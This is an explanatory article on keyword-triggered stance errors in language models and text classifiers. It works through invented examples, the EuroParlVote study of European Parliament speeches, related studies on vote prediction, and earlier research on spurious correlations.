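# Keyword-triggered predictions in language models: when topic words override the stated stance of a text

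## What a keyword-triggered prediction is

Researchers, companies and public websites use language models (programs that have learned from large collections of text how to process and produce it) to label whether a text is for or against something, such as a bill, a candidate or a policy. A keyword-triggered prediction is a mistake in which the model bases its label on a word that shows the text's topic, although the text takes the opposite position. *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (Yang, Han and Baldwin, 2025) describes this pattern in predictions of European Parliament votes, but the pattern is not specific to parliaments.

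An invented speech shows the mistake. A member of a parliament is speaking in a debate on a climate bill:

> Climate change is the gravest danger our children will face, and I have asked for climate action in this chamber for ten years. I thank the committee for its hard work. But this bill pays the largest polluters to carry on until 2045 and takes away cities' power to set stricter rules. We would be better off without it, and I cannot support it.

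Someone who reads the speech will say that the speaker is against the bill. A model that answered "for" whenever a speech mentioned climate would get this one wrong. The same rule would give the right answer for a colleague who praised the bill in the same vocabulary, so the mistake is easy to miss. A real model is unlikely to be this crude. More plausibly, its answer depends partly on the argument and partly on the word "climate", and in some speeches the word is enough to change the answer.

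### Topic, sentiment, stance and vote

The topic of the speech is climate policy, and "climate" is a topic keyword: it shows what the text is about but not which side it takes. Some words tied to a subject do carry a side. When Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko (2016), in *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets*, gathered posts from Twitter by hashtag, they listed #climatechange among the tags that leave the writer's position open and #globalwarminghoax among those that indicate opposition. A model that outputs "against" because of the word "hoax" is at least using evidence about the writer's position. (The evidence is fallible, since people also repeat the other side's slogans in order to attack them.)

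Sentiment is the positive or negative tone of a text. In the speech it is mixed, with alarm about the climate, thanks to the committee, and displeasure with the bill. A text's tone often differs from its position. *Stance Detection* (Burnham, 2023) gives the example "So excited to see Trump out of the White House!", which is cheerful but expresses opposition to Trump. The survey *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025) gives the reverse case, "The policy is harsh but necessary", which is negative in tone but supports the policy. A text can also take a side with no tone at all. Burnham's example is "I'm voting for Joe Biden", which could come from an enthusiast or from someone who regards Biden as the least bad option.

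Stance is the position a text takes for or against a stated target, such as a bill. Burnham defines it as how a person would answer a proposition, which is useful because it forces the researcher to write the proposition down. The label can flip when the target changes. Mohammad and colleagues discuss a tweet which insists that pregnant women are more than "walking incubators" and have rights too. Its stance is "favor" if the target is the legalization of abortion and "against" if the target is the pro-life movement. The same is true of the climate speech. *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026) defines a tweet as "in favor" on climate change if it expresses belief in the problem or concern about it. Our speaker is plainly in favor under that definition, but against if the target is the bill. The output "for" is therefore an error only relative to a target, so researchers need to fix the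 target before counting such errors.

Some texts give no clue to the writer's stance. Mohammad and colleagues distinguish these from neutral texts, because the writer may still have a preference. *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?* (2026) points out that support or opposition in a conversation can also depend on what someone said earlier. For example, "I agree with the last speaker" has no readable stance by itself.

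The vote comes after the speech and is a separate fact. In a roll-call vote, the parliament records each member's choice by name. Researchers like these records because they supply labels for thousands of speeches without anyone reading them. A vote used this way is an outcome label, the recorded result that a model must predict. Abercrombie and Batista-Navarro (2019) reviewed 61 studies of parliamentary debates in *Sentiment and position-taking analysis of parliamentary debates* and found that roll-call votes were the most common source of labels, used in 21 studies. They also found disagreement about whether votes are reliable labels. Computer scientists tended to treat the vote as the true position behind the speech, while political scientists tended to compare the vote with the speech.

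In the example, the speaker's vote could differ from the stance of the speech. The speaker might give in to the party leadership and vote for the bill, or an amendment might restore the powers of cities before the vote. The outcome label would then be "for", and the keyword rule's prediction would count as correct even though it got the stance of the speech wrong.

### Trained classifiers and instructed language models

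A text classifier is a program that assigns a text one label from a fixed list. The simplest kind counts words. Each word in its vocabulary has a weight, positive if the word favors the label "for" and negative if it favors "against". The program adds up the weights of the words in the text and converts the sum *s* into a probability of "for" with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−s)).

Suppose such a classifier gives "climate" a weight of +1.5, "thank" +0.4, "worse" −0.9, "cannot" −1.1, and every other word in the speech zero. "Climate" occurs twice, so the sum is 3.0 + 0.4 − 0.9 − 1.1 = 1.4, which gives "for" a probability of about 80%. Because the classifier has no access to word order, it cannot represent that "cannot" applies to "support it", or that everything before "But" is a concession.

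Supervised training sets these weights using texts whose correct labels come from people or records. A procedure adjusts the weights until the outputs match the labels as closely as possible. Modern supervised classifiers do the same with a neural network that has already learned general patterns of language, so they can take word order and context into account. They still need labelled examples for each task, and Burnham cites research suggesting a minimum of 1,000 to 2,000 texts.

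An instructed language model works without that step. The researcher writes a description of the task ("Does this speaker support the bill? Answer for or against"), adds the speech, and takes the model's reply as the label. The model is called zero-shot when it is given only instructions, with no training or examples for the task. Its developer has still trained it on an enormous amount of other text, some of which probably discusses climate bills. An intermediate kind of model takes a text and a hypothesis, such as "the speaker supports the bill", and predicts whether a human reader would infer the hypothesis from the text. It can also work without examples for the particular task.

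Someone checking a supervised classifier's labels can open the training set and count how often texts containing "climate" are labeled "for". They usually can't do this with an instructed model, because the developer has not published the text it was trained on.

### Shortcuts, correlation and reliance

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in familiar data but is not what the model is supposed to judge. In the standard example, from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), image networks recognize cows on grass but fail when the cow is on a beach, because grass had become a predictor of "cow". Geirhos and colleagues distinguish the opportunity for a shortcut in the data from the decision rule a model learns. Most confusion about keyword errors comes from treating these two as the same thing.

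The opportunity has a simple formal definition, which Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, use for text classifiers. Let Y be the label and A an attribute of the text, such as whether it contains the word "climate". A is correlated with Y when

P(Y given A) ≠ P(Y).

Knowing whether the keyword is present changes the odds of the label. This describes a collection of texts, so one can check it without running a model.

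Reliance is a property of a model. Let *x′* be a version of a text *x* in which A has changed and everything else, including the stance, has stayed the same. A model *f* relies on A if *f*(*x′*) differs from *f*(*x*) for at least some texts. The word-counting classifier above meets this definition. Replacing "climate" in the speech with a synonym that has a weight of zero lowers the sum from 1.4 to −1.6 and the probability of "for" from about 80% to about 17%, even though the speaker's position is unchanged.

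A trained model may use only some of the attributes that correlate with the label, as Ravuru and Srivastava note, so a correlation between a word and a label does not show that the model relies on the word. For example, a model whose answer depended entirely on sentences like "I cannot support it" would give the same output whatever the speech called the climate, even if that word correlated strongly with the label in the training data. A model can also rely on a word that has no correlation with stance in the texts a researcher wants to label, if it learned the association elsewhere.

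Whether a correlated feature counts as a shortcut also depends on the task. *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (2020) proposes a rough test for single words, in which the link between a word and a label is genuine if, all else being equal, one would expect the word to help determine the label. In film reviews, "enjoyable" meets this test but "Spielberg" doesn't, even if films by that director mostly get good reviews. The more general survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) makes the dependence on the task explicit. The topic should never decide the answer when the task is to label stance. But if the task is to forecast a vote from a vague speech, the support that climate bills usually attract is legitimate evidence, and a sensible forecaster would use it unless the speaker had announced a vote against.

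### Which texts reveal the error

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 speeches on various bills, each clearly for or against the bill under debate. The keyword rule outputs "for" if a speech contains "climate" and "against" if it doesn't. Sorting the speeches by keyword and by stance gives four cells. The numbers here are invented.

| | Stance: for | Stance: against |
|---|---|---|
| "Climate" present | 600 speeches; rule outputs "for" (right) | 100 speeches; rule outputs "for" (wrong) |
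| "Climate" absent | 100 speeches; rule outputs "against" (wrong) | 200 speeches; rule outputs "against" (right) |

The keyword and the stance are correlated in this collection, since 70% of all speeches are supportive, compared with 86% of those that mention climate (600 of 700). The keyword rule ignores the speeches' arguments but still labels 800 speeches correctly, an accuracy of 80%.

In the cells where the keyword rule is right, a model that follows it makes the same predictions as a model that uses the argument. The 100 speeches that contain the keyword but oppose the bill can help distinguish the two. These are counter-evidence texts, which contain the keyword but have the opposite true label from the one that usually goes with it. The 100 supportive speeches without the keyword can also help, but less reliably, because many models that treat "climate" as a sign of support will not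 treat its absence as a sign of opposition.

Errors on counter-evidence texts are still not enough, since a model might output "for" too often in general. The 200 opposing speeches that never mention climate serve as the control. Four imaginary models show how the comparison works:

| Model | Overall accuracy | Outputs "for" on opposing speeches with "climate" | Outputs "for" on opposing speeches without it |
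|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule | 80% | 100% | 0% |
| Uses the argument, with random slips in 20% of each cell | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| Always outputs "for" | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The gap between the last two columns distinguishes the keyword rule from the model that uses the argument but sometimes makes mistakes, which overall accuracy cannot do. Ravuru and Srivastava build a screening test on a comparison of this kind.

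Checking whether a model outputs "for" more often when the keyword is present does not show whether its predictions are keyword-triggered. Even a perfect model outputs "for" on 86% of the speeches that mention climate and on 33% of the others, because those are the percentages of speeches whose speakers are in favor.

A large gap between the two opposing groups strongly suggests reliance but doesn't prove it. Opponents of a climate bill may tend to praise its aims before objecting, while opponents of a fisheries bill object immediately. A model that handles concessions poorly would then produce the same gap even if the word "climate" had no effect on its predictions. The definition of reliance therefore requires a test that changes the word and keeps the rest of the text the same.

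### Who is affected

Political scientists are the most obvious users. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic fields, describes their use on speeches, party platforms, social media posts and legislative records. *Stay Tuned* (Griswold, Robbins and Pollard, 2025) lists applications of stance detection, including identifying views on COVID-19 health mandates and news media's positions on political topics.

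The harm from keyword-triggered errors depends on what the researcher wants to know. In the example above, the keyword rule labels exactly 700 speeches "for", which is the true total, because its two kinds of error happen to cancel. A researcher who needs only that total would get the right answer. A researcher studying dissent over climate bills would find none, because the rule labels every speech that mentions climate "for", when only 86% are. The speakers it mislabels there support the cause but reject a particular measure, and they are often the most interesting ones in a debate.

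Services that monitor opinion for companies or public bodies face the same problem, usually with less data to check predictions against. *ParlAI Vote* (Lin, Mao and colleagues, 2025) presents a public website that shows model predictions beside the actual votes of members of the European Parliament, so visitors can see where the two differ. A company tracking social media attitudes to a new regulation has no such voting record and would have to label a sample of posts by hand to check its predictions.

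In content moderation, keyword-triggered predictions harm individual users. Suppose a platform removes posts that support a violent organization and uses a model to find them. Posts that condemn the organization also contain its name and slogans. If the name alone triggers the label "support", the platform deletes posts by the organization's critics.

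## The evidence from votes in the European Parliament

The claim that topic words can override a speaker's argument rests mainly on one dataset, EuroParlVote, which Yang, Han and Baldwin described in September 2025. It links about 22,000 speeches from European Parliament debates to the speakers' votes. *Demographics and Democracy* (2025), a conference paper by the same researchers, has the same tables and error analysis, so it shouldn't count as a second study.

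### The dataset and the task

Yang and colleagues took seven years of roll-call votes from HowTheyVote.eu, a public website that republishes the Parliament's voting records, and used the document references in those records to find the matching debates. They kept a speech only if the speaker voted for or against the motion. The speeches are in the EU's 24 official languages, and the models received them untranslated.

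Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) mostly vote in favor. In the training set, 16,713 speeches come from members who voted For and 2,293 from members who voted Against, so a program that always output "For" would be right 88% of the time. The test set has 774 speeches of each kind, so the same program would score 50% there.

The prompt told the model to act as an MEP, analyze the debate topic and the speech, and "state your voting position", along with its reasoning and a confidence score from 1 to 5. The model saw the title of the debate but not the text that the Parliament voted on. The wording also leaves some doubt about whether the model should give the speaker's vote or that of an imaginary MEP who has just heard the speech.

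The five models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, Mistral Large from the French company Mistral, and Meta's LLaMA-3.2, a small model with about 3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). All five worked zero-shot, with no solved examples in the prompt.

### How accurate the models were

Yang and colleagues compare the models with two predictors that ignore the speeches. The group-majority baseline predicts that each MEP will cast the most common vote in their political group (roughly, a European party) in the training set. The intra-group agreement predictor uses the group's majority vote on the motion being predicted. Nobody could know that majority before the vote, so they treat this predictor's score as a soft upper bound.

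| Predictor | Accuracy | Against votes predicted "For" | For votes predicted "Against" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group-majority baseline | 65.28% | about 66% | about 3% |
| LLaMA-3.2 | 67.10% | about 62% | about 4% |
| Mistral Large | 75.42% | about 32% | about 17% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 80.61% | about 22% | about 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.10% | about 23% | about 11% |
| GPT-4o | 84.20% | about 21% | about 11% |
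| Intra-group agreement | 88.28% | about 23% | about 1% |

These are the results without any information about the speaker's gender or group. The last two columns follow from the accuracies and F1 scores that Yang and colleagues report. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "For" predictions that are right) and recall (the share of For votes that the model finds). With only two labels, it reduces to

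F1 for "For" = 2T / (2T + E),

where T is the number of For votes predicted correctly and E is the total number of errors. GPT-4o made errors on 15.8% of 1,548 speeches, so E is about 245. Its F1 of 0.85 then gives a T of about 693. That leaves about 81 For votes predicted "Against", and the remaining 164 or so errors are Against votes predicted "For".

LLaMA-3.2 barely beats the group-majority baseline, and nearly all of its errors are "For" predictions. This looks more like a general lean toward "For" than an inability to tell the speeches apart. Yang and colleagues also report AUC-ROC, which is roughly the probability that a model scores a random "For" speech higher than a random "Against" speech. LLaMA-3.2's AUC-ROC is 82%, about the same as Mistral Large's, although its accuracy is eight points lower.

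GPT-4o comes within about four points of the supposed upper bound, which is set by the intra-group predictor, and slightly exceeds it on Against votes. This is possible because the predictor assumes that members always vote with their group, so it gets every rebel wrong. Rebels often announce their dissent in their speeches, and only the language model can use that information.

GPT-4o wrongly predicted "For" on about 164 of the Against speeches, or roughly a fifth of them. Words like "climate" can account for at most that many errors, and probably far fewer, since other mistakes also cause wrong "For" predictions.

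These figures are still a concern for anyone labelling ordinary parliamentary speeches. If GPT-4o's error rates stayed the same but only 12% of the votes were Against, as in the training set, it would be right about 88% of the time, no better than always answering "For". Only about half of its "Against" labels would be correct. LLaMA-3.2 would be right about 89% of the time but would miss most of the Against votes.

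### The errors that Yang and colleagues describe

Yang and colleagues examined GPT-4o's wrong vote predictions and described three patterns, one of which is over-reliance on keywords. When a speech mentions topics that often go with For votes, such as climate policy or human rights, GPT-4o tends to predict "For" even when the speaker criticizes the proposal.

GPT-4o also confused a negative tone with opposition. One speaker called a policy's implementation disappointing and slow, then urged colleagues to "move forward together" and voted For, but GPT-4o predicted "Against". Irony also caused some errors. Another speaker remarked, "Of course, the Commission never makes mistakes", and voted Against, but GPT-4o predicted "For".

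The paper does not report how many vote errors the researchers examined or how many fit each pattern. It gives examples of the other two patterns but not of the keyword pattern.

An appendix prints one wrong vote prediction for each model, and none of the five is a clear case of a topic keyword overriding a stated stance:

- Claude's error comes closest. The speaker lists Turkey's political prisoners, torture and disappearances, then attacks the EU for still describing Turkey as a strategic partner. The speaker voted Against the report under debate, and Claude predicted "For" with the highest confidence. The human rights vocabulary may have caused this. But the model may instead have assumed that the report was as critical of Turkey as the speaker was, in which case it got the content of the report wrong.
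- LLaMA's error concerns a strategy to cut methane emissions. The speaker welcomes the strategy, asks that it not overburden small farms, and then voted Against. Most human readers would probably have predicted "For" too.
- Gemini's error concerns the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, a charge on the carbon content of imports. The speaker criticizes the original proposal, praises the colleague who improved it, and never announces a vote. Gemini predicted "For" and the vote was Against.
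- GPT-4o's error goes in the opposite direction from the keyword pattern. The debate was about a proposed repeal of a ban on female genital mutilation. The speaker invokes human rights and ends by supporting the Parliament's resolution "with full conviction" (in German). GPT-4o predicted "Against", and its explanation treats the vote as if it were on the repeal. It understood the speaker's view but applied it to the wrong target.
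- Mistral predicted "Against" from a speech that complains about cuts to the farm budget but says that farmers need the policy. The speaker voted For, so this fits the pattern of taking tone for stance.

Five examples are too few to show how common any pattern is, and Yang and colleagues may have chosen them for other reasons. But the examples do show that when a model wrongly predicts "For" on a speech about climate or human rights, the keyword isn't necessarily the cause.

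Yang and colleagues ran one controlled test of a detail that should be irrelevant, the speaker's gender. Mistral Large's accuracy was 77.83% when they told it that every speaker was male and 70.64% when they told it that every speaker was female. The speeches were identical, so Mistral's predictions depend on the stated gender. GPT-4o's accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points. The paper includes no equivalent test for words like "climate", which would be needed to support the keyword claim.

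### The follow-up study

Two of the three researchers also worked on ParlAI Vote, the public website that shows predictions beside actual votes and stores the model's explanation for each prediction. Lin and colleagues used explanations from GPT-4o, LLaMA-3.2 and Gemini 2.5 to study prediction errors for two political groups, the right-wing European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR) and the far-right Identity and Democracy (ID).

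They say the models predict "For" when they see "climate" or "human rights" and "Against" when they see "national sovereignty" or "protecting borders", and go wrong when a speaker uses the words to argue for the other side. Unlike "climate", "national sovereignty" does give some evidence of stance, though weak, because someone who brings it up in a debate on EU law is quite likely to be objecting to something.

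Lin and colleagues also found that models mistook criticism for a wish to reform. When an ECR or ID member called a proposal bureaucratic or harmful to national authority, the models predicted "For", even though the member opposed it. Their explanation is that centrist and left-wing groups often criticize a proposal to improve it, while groups on the right may use similar criticism to oppose it.

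This seems to conflict with the earlier paper, where criticism pushed GPT-4o toward "Against". Both effects could be real, in different speeches or different models. But if criticism can explain both a wrong "For" and a wrong "Against", it can explain almost any error on a critical speech after the fact. To be useful, the account would have to predict which error will occur.

In the last type of error, the models tended to answer "For" by default when they were unsure. The original paper provides some independent support for this. When Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o predict votes from machine-translated speeches, its accuracy fell from 84.20% to between 75.84% and 78.10%, depending on the translator. The F1 scores imply that nearly all the extra errors were wrong "For" predictions, which rose from about 164 to between 250 and 290, while wrong "Against" predictions rose by 10 or fewer. Translation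 presumably made the arguments harder to follow without making the speeches more favorable, so a default to "For" is a natural explanation. However, topic words that survive translation when the argument doesn't could have the same effect.

Keyword mistakes were the most common of the three types, followed by misread criticism and then uncertain answers. The shares appear only in a bar chart, and the text gives neither the number of errors nor the rules for sorting them. Some errors belong to more than one type. The sorting also relies on the models' own explanations, which may not reflect what determined the predictions.

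The paper does count 792 high-confidence errors by GPT-4o, but on a separate task, guessing whether the speaker was a man or a woman. "Human rights" appeared in the explanations for 68 of the errors, and in 65 of those the guess was "female". This suggests that GPT-4o connects the topic with women. It isn't evidence about votes, and because the count leaves out correct guesses, it doesn't show how often the association led to a wrong guess.

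### Which political groups the models get wrong

Lin and colleagues chose ECR and ID because, they write, these groups show the largest drops in accuracy. The table in the original paper doesn't support this for GPT-4o or Gemini. These are the accuracies for the three models whose explanations they studied, without group information in the prompt:

| Political group | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | LLaMA-3.2 |
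|---|---|---|---|
| The Left (far left) | 75.19% | 68.42% | 47.40% |
| Greens/EFA (left) | 66.21% | 64.83% | 61.40% |
| Socialists and Democrats (center-left) | 88.09% | 76.17% | 88.94% |
| Renew (center) | 88.49% | 80.58% | 86.33% |
| European People's Party (center-right) | 82.99% | 79.59% | 81.29% |
| ECR (right) | 83.78% | 76.13% | 53.60% |
| ID (far right) | 86.07% | 80.36% | 60.00% |

GPT-4o does worst on the Greens and second worst on the Left. Gemini, Claude and Mistral also do worst on these two groups. Only LLaMA-3.2 does badly on ECR and ID, and it does even worse on the Left. An analysis of keyword errors that covers only ECR and ID therefore omits the groups on which the better models do worst.

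The percentages seem to come from the development set, a second balanced set of 1,548 speeches, rather than the test set. For example, 66.21% is 96 of 145 speeches, and the development set has 145 speeches by Greens where the test set has 140. The group results therefore don't average to the headline 84.20%. The samples are fairly small, but the gap of almost 18 points between the Greens and ECR is too large to be mostly chance. The gap of about nine points between the Left and ECR is less certain.

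To explain why the Greens are so hard to predict, Yang and colleagues suggest that far-right speeches are more uniform or direct, while far-left speeches may have a more varied vocabulary or more abstract reasoning, but they don't test this. Another untested hypothesis is that Greens and Left members often reject climate or human rights measures as too weak. Their speeches would then be counter-evidence texts, full of words that suggest support although the vote is Against.

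The speech on the carbon border charge fits this idea. The speaker said that the Commission's proposals "lacked ambition" and treated the poorest countries unfairly, and Gemini's explanation described these complaints as a request for improvements within the scheme. But this is a single speech, and the appendix doesn't name the speaker's group. EuroParlVote is public, so a researcher could test the hypothesis on Against votes by Greens and Left members, comparing how often a model predicts "For" in climate and rights debates with how often it does so in debates on other topics, such as fisheries or budgets.

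Differences in how groups vote complicate any comparison of the model's accuracy between them. LLaMA-3.2 predicts "For" on about 79% of the test speeches, so it will score well on groups that usually vote For and poorly on groups that often vote Against, whatever words their members use. The paper doesn't break the votes down by group, so readers can't tell from the table alone whether a low score reflects this effect or difficulty in understanding the group's speeches.

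The same effect may explain why a separate study found nearly the opposite ranking. In *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament with Large Language Models*, Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025) had versions of Llama and Qwen (a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba) predict 27,770 individual votes on 47 proposals from 2024. The models received a description of each MEP, usually including party and group, along with anonymized speeches by the groups' representatives. Their predictions were among the most accurate for the Greens and the least accurate for ECR, ID and the Left.

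Kreutner and colleagues kept the natural mix of votes, about 77% of them For, and their best model consistently predicted too many For votes. Such a model will do well on groups that usually join the majority. EuroParlVote's balanced sets contain many more Against votes, so accuracy there depends more on predicting when a group dissents. The description of the MEP also affects the results, since it lets a model predict from what it has learned about a party while making little use of the speech.

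Kreutner and colleagues also ran the models without any MEP description. The larger Llama and Qwen models each voted for 43 of the 47 proposals, and the smaller Llama for 46. These proposals covered many subjects, so particular topic words are unlikely to be the whole explanation for the lean toward "For". Llama classified about two thirds of the speeches as supportive, which may explain part of the lean.

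### Newer models

The models in EuroParlVote date from September 2024 to April 2025 and are several generations old. As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a rerun on 2026 models, so it is unknown how often current models make these errors on the same speeches. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen and Elderson Nosti, 2026) also compares models with real votes, but its models vote on the motions themselves. This measures their political leaning, not whether they misread speeches.

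The nearest recent evidence comes from Britain. In *Two Centuries of Sexism in British Parliament*, Khursheed, Sawkar and KhudaBukhsh (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to label the stance of 6,531 speeches on women's suffrage and political representation. They found the speeches by searching for phrases such as "women's suffrage", so supporters and opponents share much of the vocabulary, and a model that relied on topic alone would have little basis for telling them apart.

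Two researchers read a random sample of 300 speeches and agreed on a label for each: for, against, both or irrelevant. The labels describe the stance taken in the speech, not the speaker's vote. Claude matched 83.3% of the labels, compared with 68.7% for a classifier that uses word frequencies. Claude's F1 score was 0.80 for supportive speeches and 0.75 for opposing ones.

Khursheed and colleagues' setting was easier than EuroParlVote in one respect, because the prompt asked directly about stance and included up to five speeches on either side for context. Their sample had only 30 opposing speeches, and Claude labelled 21 of them correctly. The per-label scores don't show whether it labelled the other nine "for", "both" or "irrelevant", and only a "for" label could be a keyword-triggered prediction.

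## How text classifiers come to rely on topic words

A supervised classifier can come to rely on topic words even when its training works as intended, because training gives more weight to any word that helps predict the labels, whether or not the word relates to the speaker's position.

### Why training rewards a topic word

Take the invented collection of 1,000 speeches again. Of the 700 that mention climate, 600 are for the bill under debate and 100 are against. Suppose a researcher trains the word-counting classifier on them, noting only whether each word occurs in a speech. All the weights start at zero, so the classifier gives every speech a 50% probability of "for". The training procedure then goes through the speeches and changes the weight of each word they contain in proportion to

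*y* − *p*,

where *y* is 1 if the label is "for" and 0 if it is "against", and *p* is the probability of "for" that the classifier gave. A supportive speech therefore pushes the weights of all its words up by 0.5 units, and an opposing speech pushes them down by 0.5. Here are the totals for three words, with invented counts for "support" and "reject":

| Word | Speeches for | Speeches against | First push on the weight |
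|---|---|---|---|
| "climate" | 600 | 100 | +250 |
| "support" | 300 | 200 | +50 |
| "reject" | 0 | 20 | −10 |

In this collection, "reject" always indicates the correct stance, while "climate" indicates the wrong one in one speech out of seven. But the first training step changes the weight of "climate" 25 times as much as that of "reject", because the changes are summed over speeches and "climate" occurs in far more of them.

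Individual stance words tend to be rare because there are many ways to oppose something. One speaker rejects the bill, another would send it back to committee, and a third says that the country would be better off without it. Each phrase appears in only a small share of the examples, while nearly everyone in a climate debate uses the word "climate".

The word "support" is common, but opponents use it too, in sentences like "I cannot support it", so many of the training updates to its weight cancel out. A neural network can learn to tell the two uses apart, but only with enough examples.

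The topic word also affects what the classifier learns next. If the classifier used only "climate", training would bring its probability of "for" on climate speeches to about 86%, the share that are supportive. The error on each supportive climate speech would then fall from 0.5 to 0.14, so the classifier would learn little more from those 600 speeches about how people express support. The 100 opposing speeches would each have an error of 0.86 and would greatly change the weight of every word they contain, including "reject". With enough opposing speeches and enough training, the stance words can gain enough weight to offset the topic word. However, training procedures often penalize large weights or stop early, since a large weight on a rare word is often due to chance, and this also keeps the weights of rare stance words small.

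*Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* describes a film-review classifier in which "seagal", the surname of an actor in martial-arts films, has a larger weight than "failure". Reviewers presumably disliked many of those films, while "failure" also appears in plot descriptions.

### Climate tweets in a stance competition

In *SemEval-2016 Task 6*, Mohammad, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2016) describe a competition in which 19 teams classified the stance of tweets toward five targets, including "Climate Change is a Real Concern". In *Mitigating Biases of Large Language Models in Stance Detection*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) report that 335 tweets were in favor of this target, 26 were against it and 203 had neither label.

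The imbalance comes partly from how people use Twitter. Mohammad and colleagues found no hashtag used mainly by supporters of this target, but many of the tweets they collected with neutral hashtags were in favor of it. As a result, a word that only names the topic was decent evidence of stance in this collection.

A simple classifier called naive Bayes shows how much the imbalance matters. Leaving out the "neither" tweets, it computes

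log-odds of "favor" = ln(335/26) + the sum, over the words in the tweet, of ln(P(word given favor) / P(word given against)).

Log-odds are the quantity that the logistic function turns into a probability. The first term is about 2.56, so the classifier gives "favor" a probability of 93% before it takes any words into account. A word that is four times as likely in opposing tweets as in supportive ones subtracts ln 4, or 1.39. That leaves 1.17, which is still a 76% probability of "favor". A second word of the same strength would bring the probability below half, to 45%.

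The 76% is calculated correctly. If a word occurs in 2 of the 26 opposing tweets and 6 of the 335 supportive ones, it is about four times as common in opposing tweets, but three quarters of the tweets that contain it are supportive. Someone who knew only that a tweet contained the word should therefore guess "favor".

The guess is a problem when the tweet states its position in a way that the classifier can't use, or when a researcher applies the classifier to a collection with a different balance of supporters and opponents. If the two groups were equal in size, the same word should lower the probability of "favor" to 20%, but the classifier would still output 76%.

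This classifier handles only one target, so its lean toward "favor" is in the starting value and not in any word. If a researcher trains a single classifier on all five targets, that lean has to move from the starting value to the words, because the other four targets (atheism, the feminist movement, Hillary Clinton and the legalization of abortion) have more opponents than supporters in the data. Across all five targets, 1,057 tweets are in favor and 2,110 are against, so the starting log-odds are ln(1,057/2,110), or −0.69.

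A word that occurred in every climate tweet and in no others would appear in 335 of the 1,057 supportive tweets (31.7%) and 26 of the 2,110 opposing ones (1.2%), giving it a weight of 3.25. The total for a climate tweet would be −0.69 + 3.25 = 2.56, the same as before, and the whole lean toward "favor" would now come from the topic word. In real tweets, no single word matches the topic this closely, so the lean would be spread over several words.

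The competing teams did poorly on this target. They had 212 supportive and only 15 opposing climate tweets to train on, and the test set had 123 supportive and 11 opposing. The score was the average of the F1 for "favor" and the F1 for "against". A rule that always predicts "favor" gets an F1 of about 84 for "favor" and zero for "against", for a score of 42.12. Mohammad and colleagues report that 14 of the 19 teams scored lower than this rule on climate, including the overall winner, which scored 41.63. A baseline that used single words scored 38.39. The best team on this target had concentrated on it and scored 54.86.

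The test set has 11 opposing tweets, so one or two lucky guesses can change a score noticeably. The scores also don't show which words the systems relied on, though they do show that most systems were no better on this target than a rule that ignores the tweet's text.

Training one of the organizers' classifiers on all five targets raised its score on climate from 42.35 to 47.76 but lowered its scores on the other four. Mohammad and colleagues think the extra data helped because it contained more examples of opposition. Joint training can therefore teach a classifier to associate topic words with a stance and still improve its results, if the classifier also learns more about how opposition is expressed.

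### Earlier findings in other tasks

Researchers have found similar shortcuts in many kinds of text classification. A well-known case is natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. People who were paid to write contradicting sentences often just added a negation, so words like "not" became a sign of contradiction.

Schiller, Daxenberger and Gurevych (2020), in *Stance Detection Benchmark*, borrowed a test from that field. They trained stance classifiers on ten datasets, then added the phrase "and false is not true", which doesn't affect stance, to every sentence in the test data. The average F1 fell by 4.3% for models trained on a single dataset and by 12.3% for a model trained on all ten. The joint model had scored higher before the phrase was added (0.67 against 0.62), but it lost that lead afterward.

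Schiller and colleagues suspect that the joint model learned more of the datasets' quirks because it had more training data. The difference in robustness shrank when they used only a tenth of the data, which supports this. But the joint model had also trained on general language tasks beforehand, so it may have picked up some of its sensitivity to "not" from those tasks.

The closest precedent for reliance on topic words comes from argument mining, in which a program searches for sentences that make an argument. *Cross-topic Argument Mining from Heterogeneous Sources Using Attention-based Neural Networks* (2018) tests models on topics missing from their training data, then gradually adds sentences on the test topic to that data. With the added sentences, the models found more of the arguments but also mistook more sentences that made no argument for arguments. The paper concludes that models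 emphasize topic information over more general features when topic information is available.

In *Spurious Correlations in Cross-Topic Argument Mining*, Jakobsen, Barrett and Søgaard (2021) trained models based on BERT, a Google language model, to label sentences as "argument for", "argument against" or "no argument". They trained on seven controversial topics and tested on an eighth. To estimate how much each word mattered, they used LIME, a tool that makes many altered copies of a sentence and fits a simple weighted model to the changes in the prediction. They then listed the 20 most influential words for each topic.

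For gun control, the list included "guns", "criminals" and "background" but no word that marks an argument, such as "if" or "because". Jakobsen and colleagues state that 62.5% of the top words were topic words. But in their printed lists, only about 53 of the 160 words, or a third, are topic words, and another third are words like "the" and "is". Still, topic words outnumber argument words by almost three to one.

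A second experiment is more convincing because it changed the model's input. Jakobsen and colleagues trained a model with all nouns, verbs and adjectives hidden except 67 that occur in all eight topics. On those topics, its F1 score was much lower than the ordinary model's (0.50 against 0.64). It scored higher than the ordinary model on online debates about vaccination, where the task was only to find claims (0.57 against 0.50), and slightly higher on Wikipedia sentences covering 50 topics (0.67 against 0.66). Words about guns or wages thus seem to improve predictions in related debates and worsen them in distant ones. A test on a new topic can miss the problem if that topic shares much of its vocabulary with the old ones.

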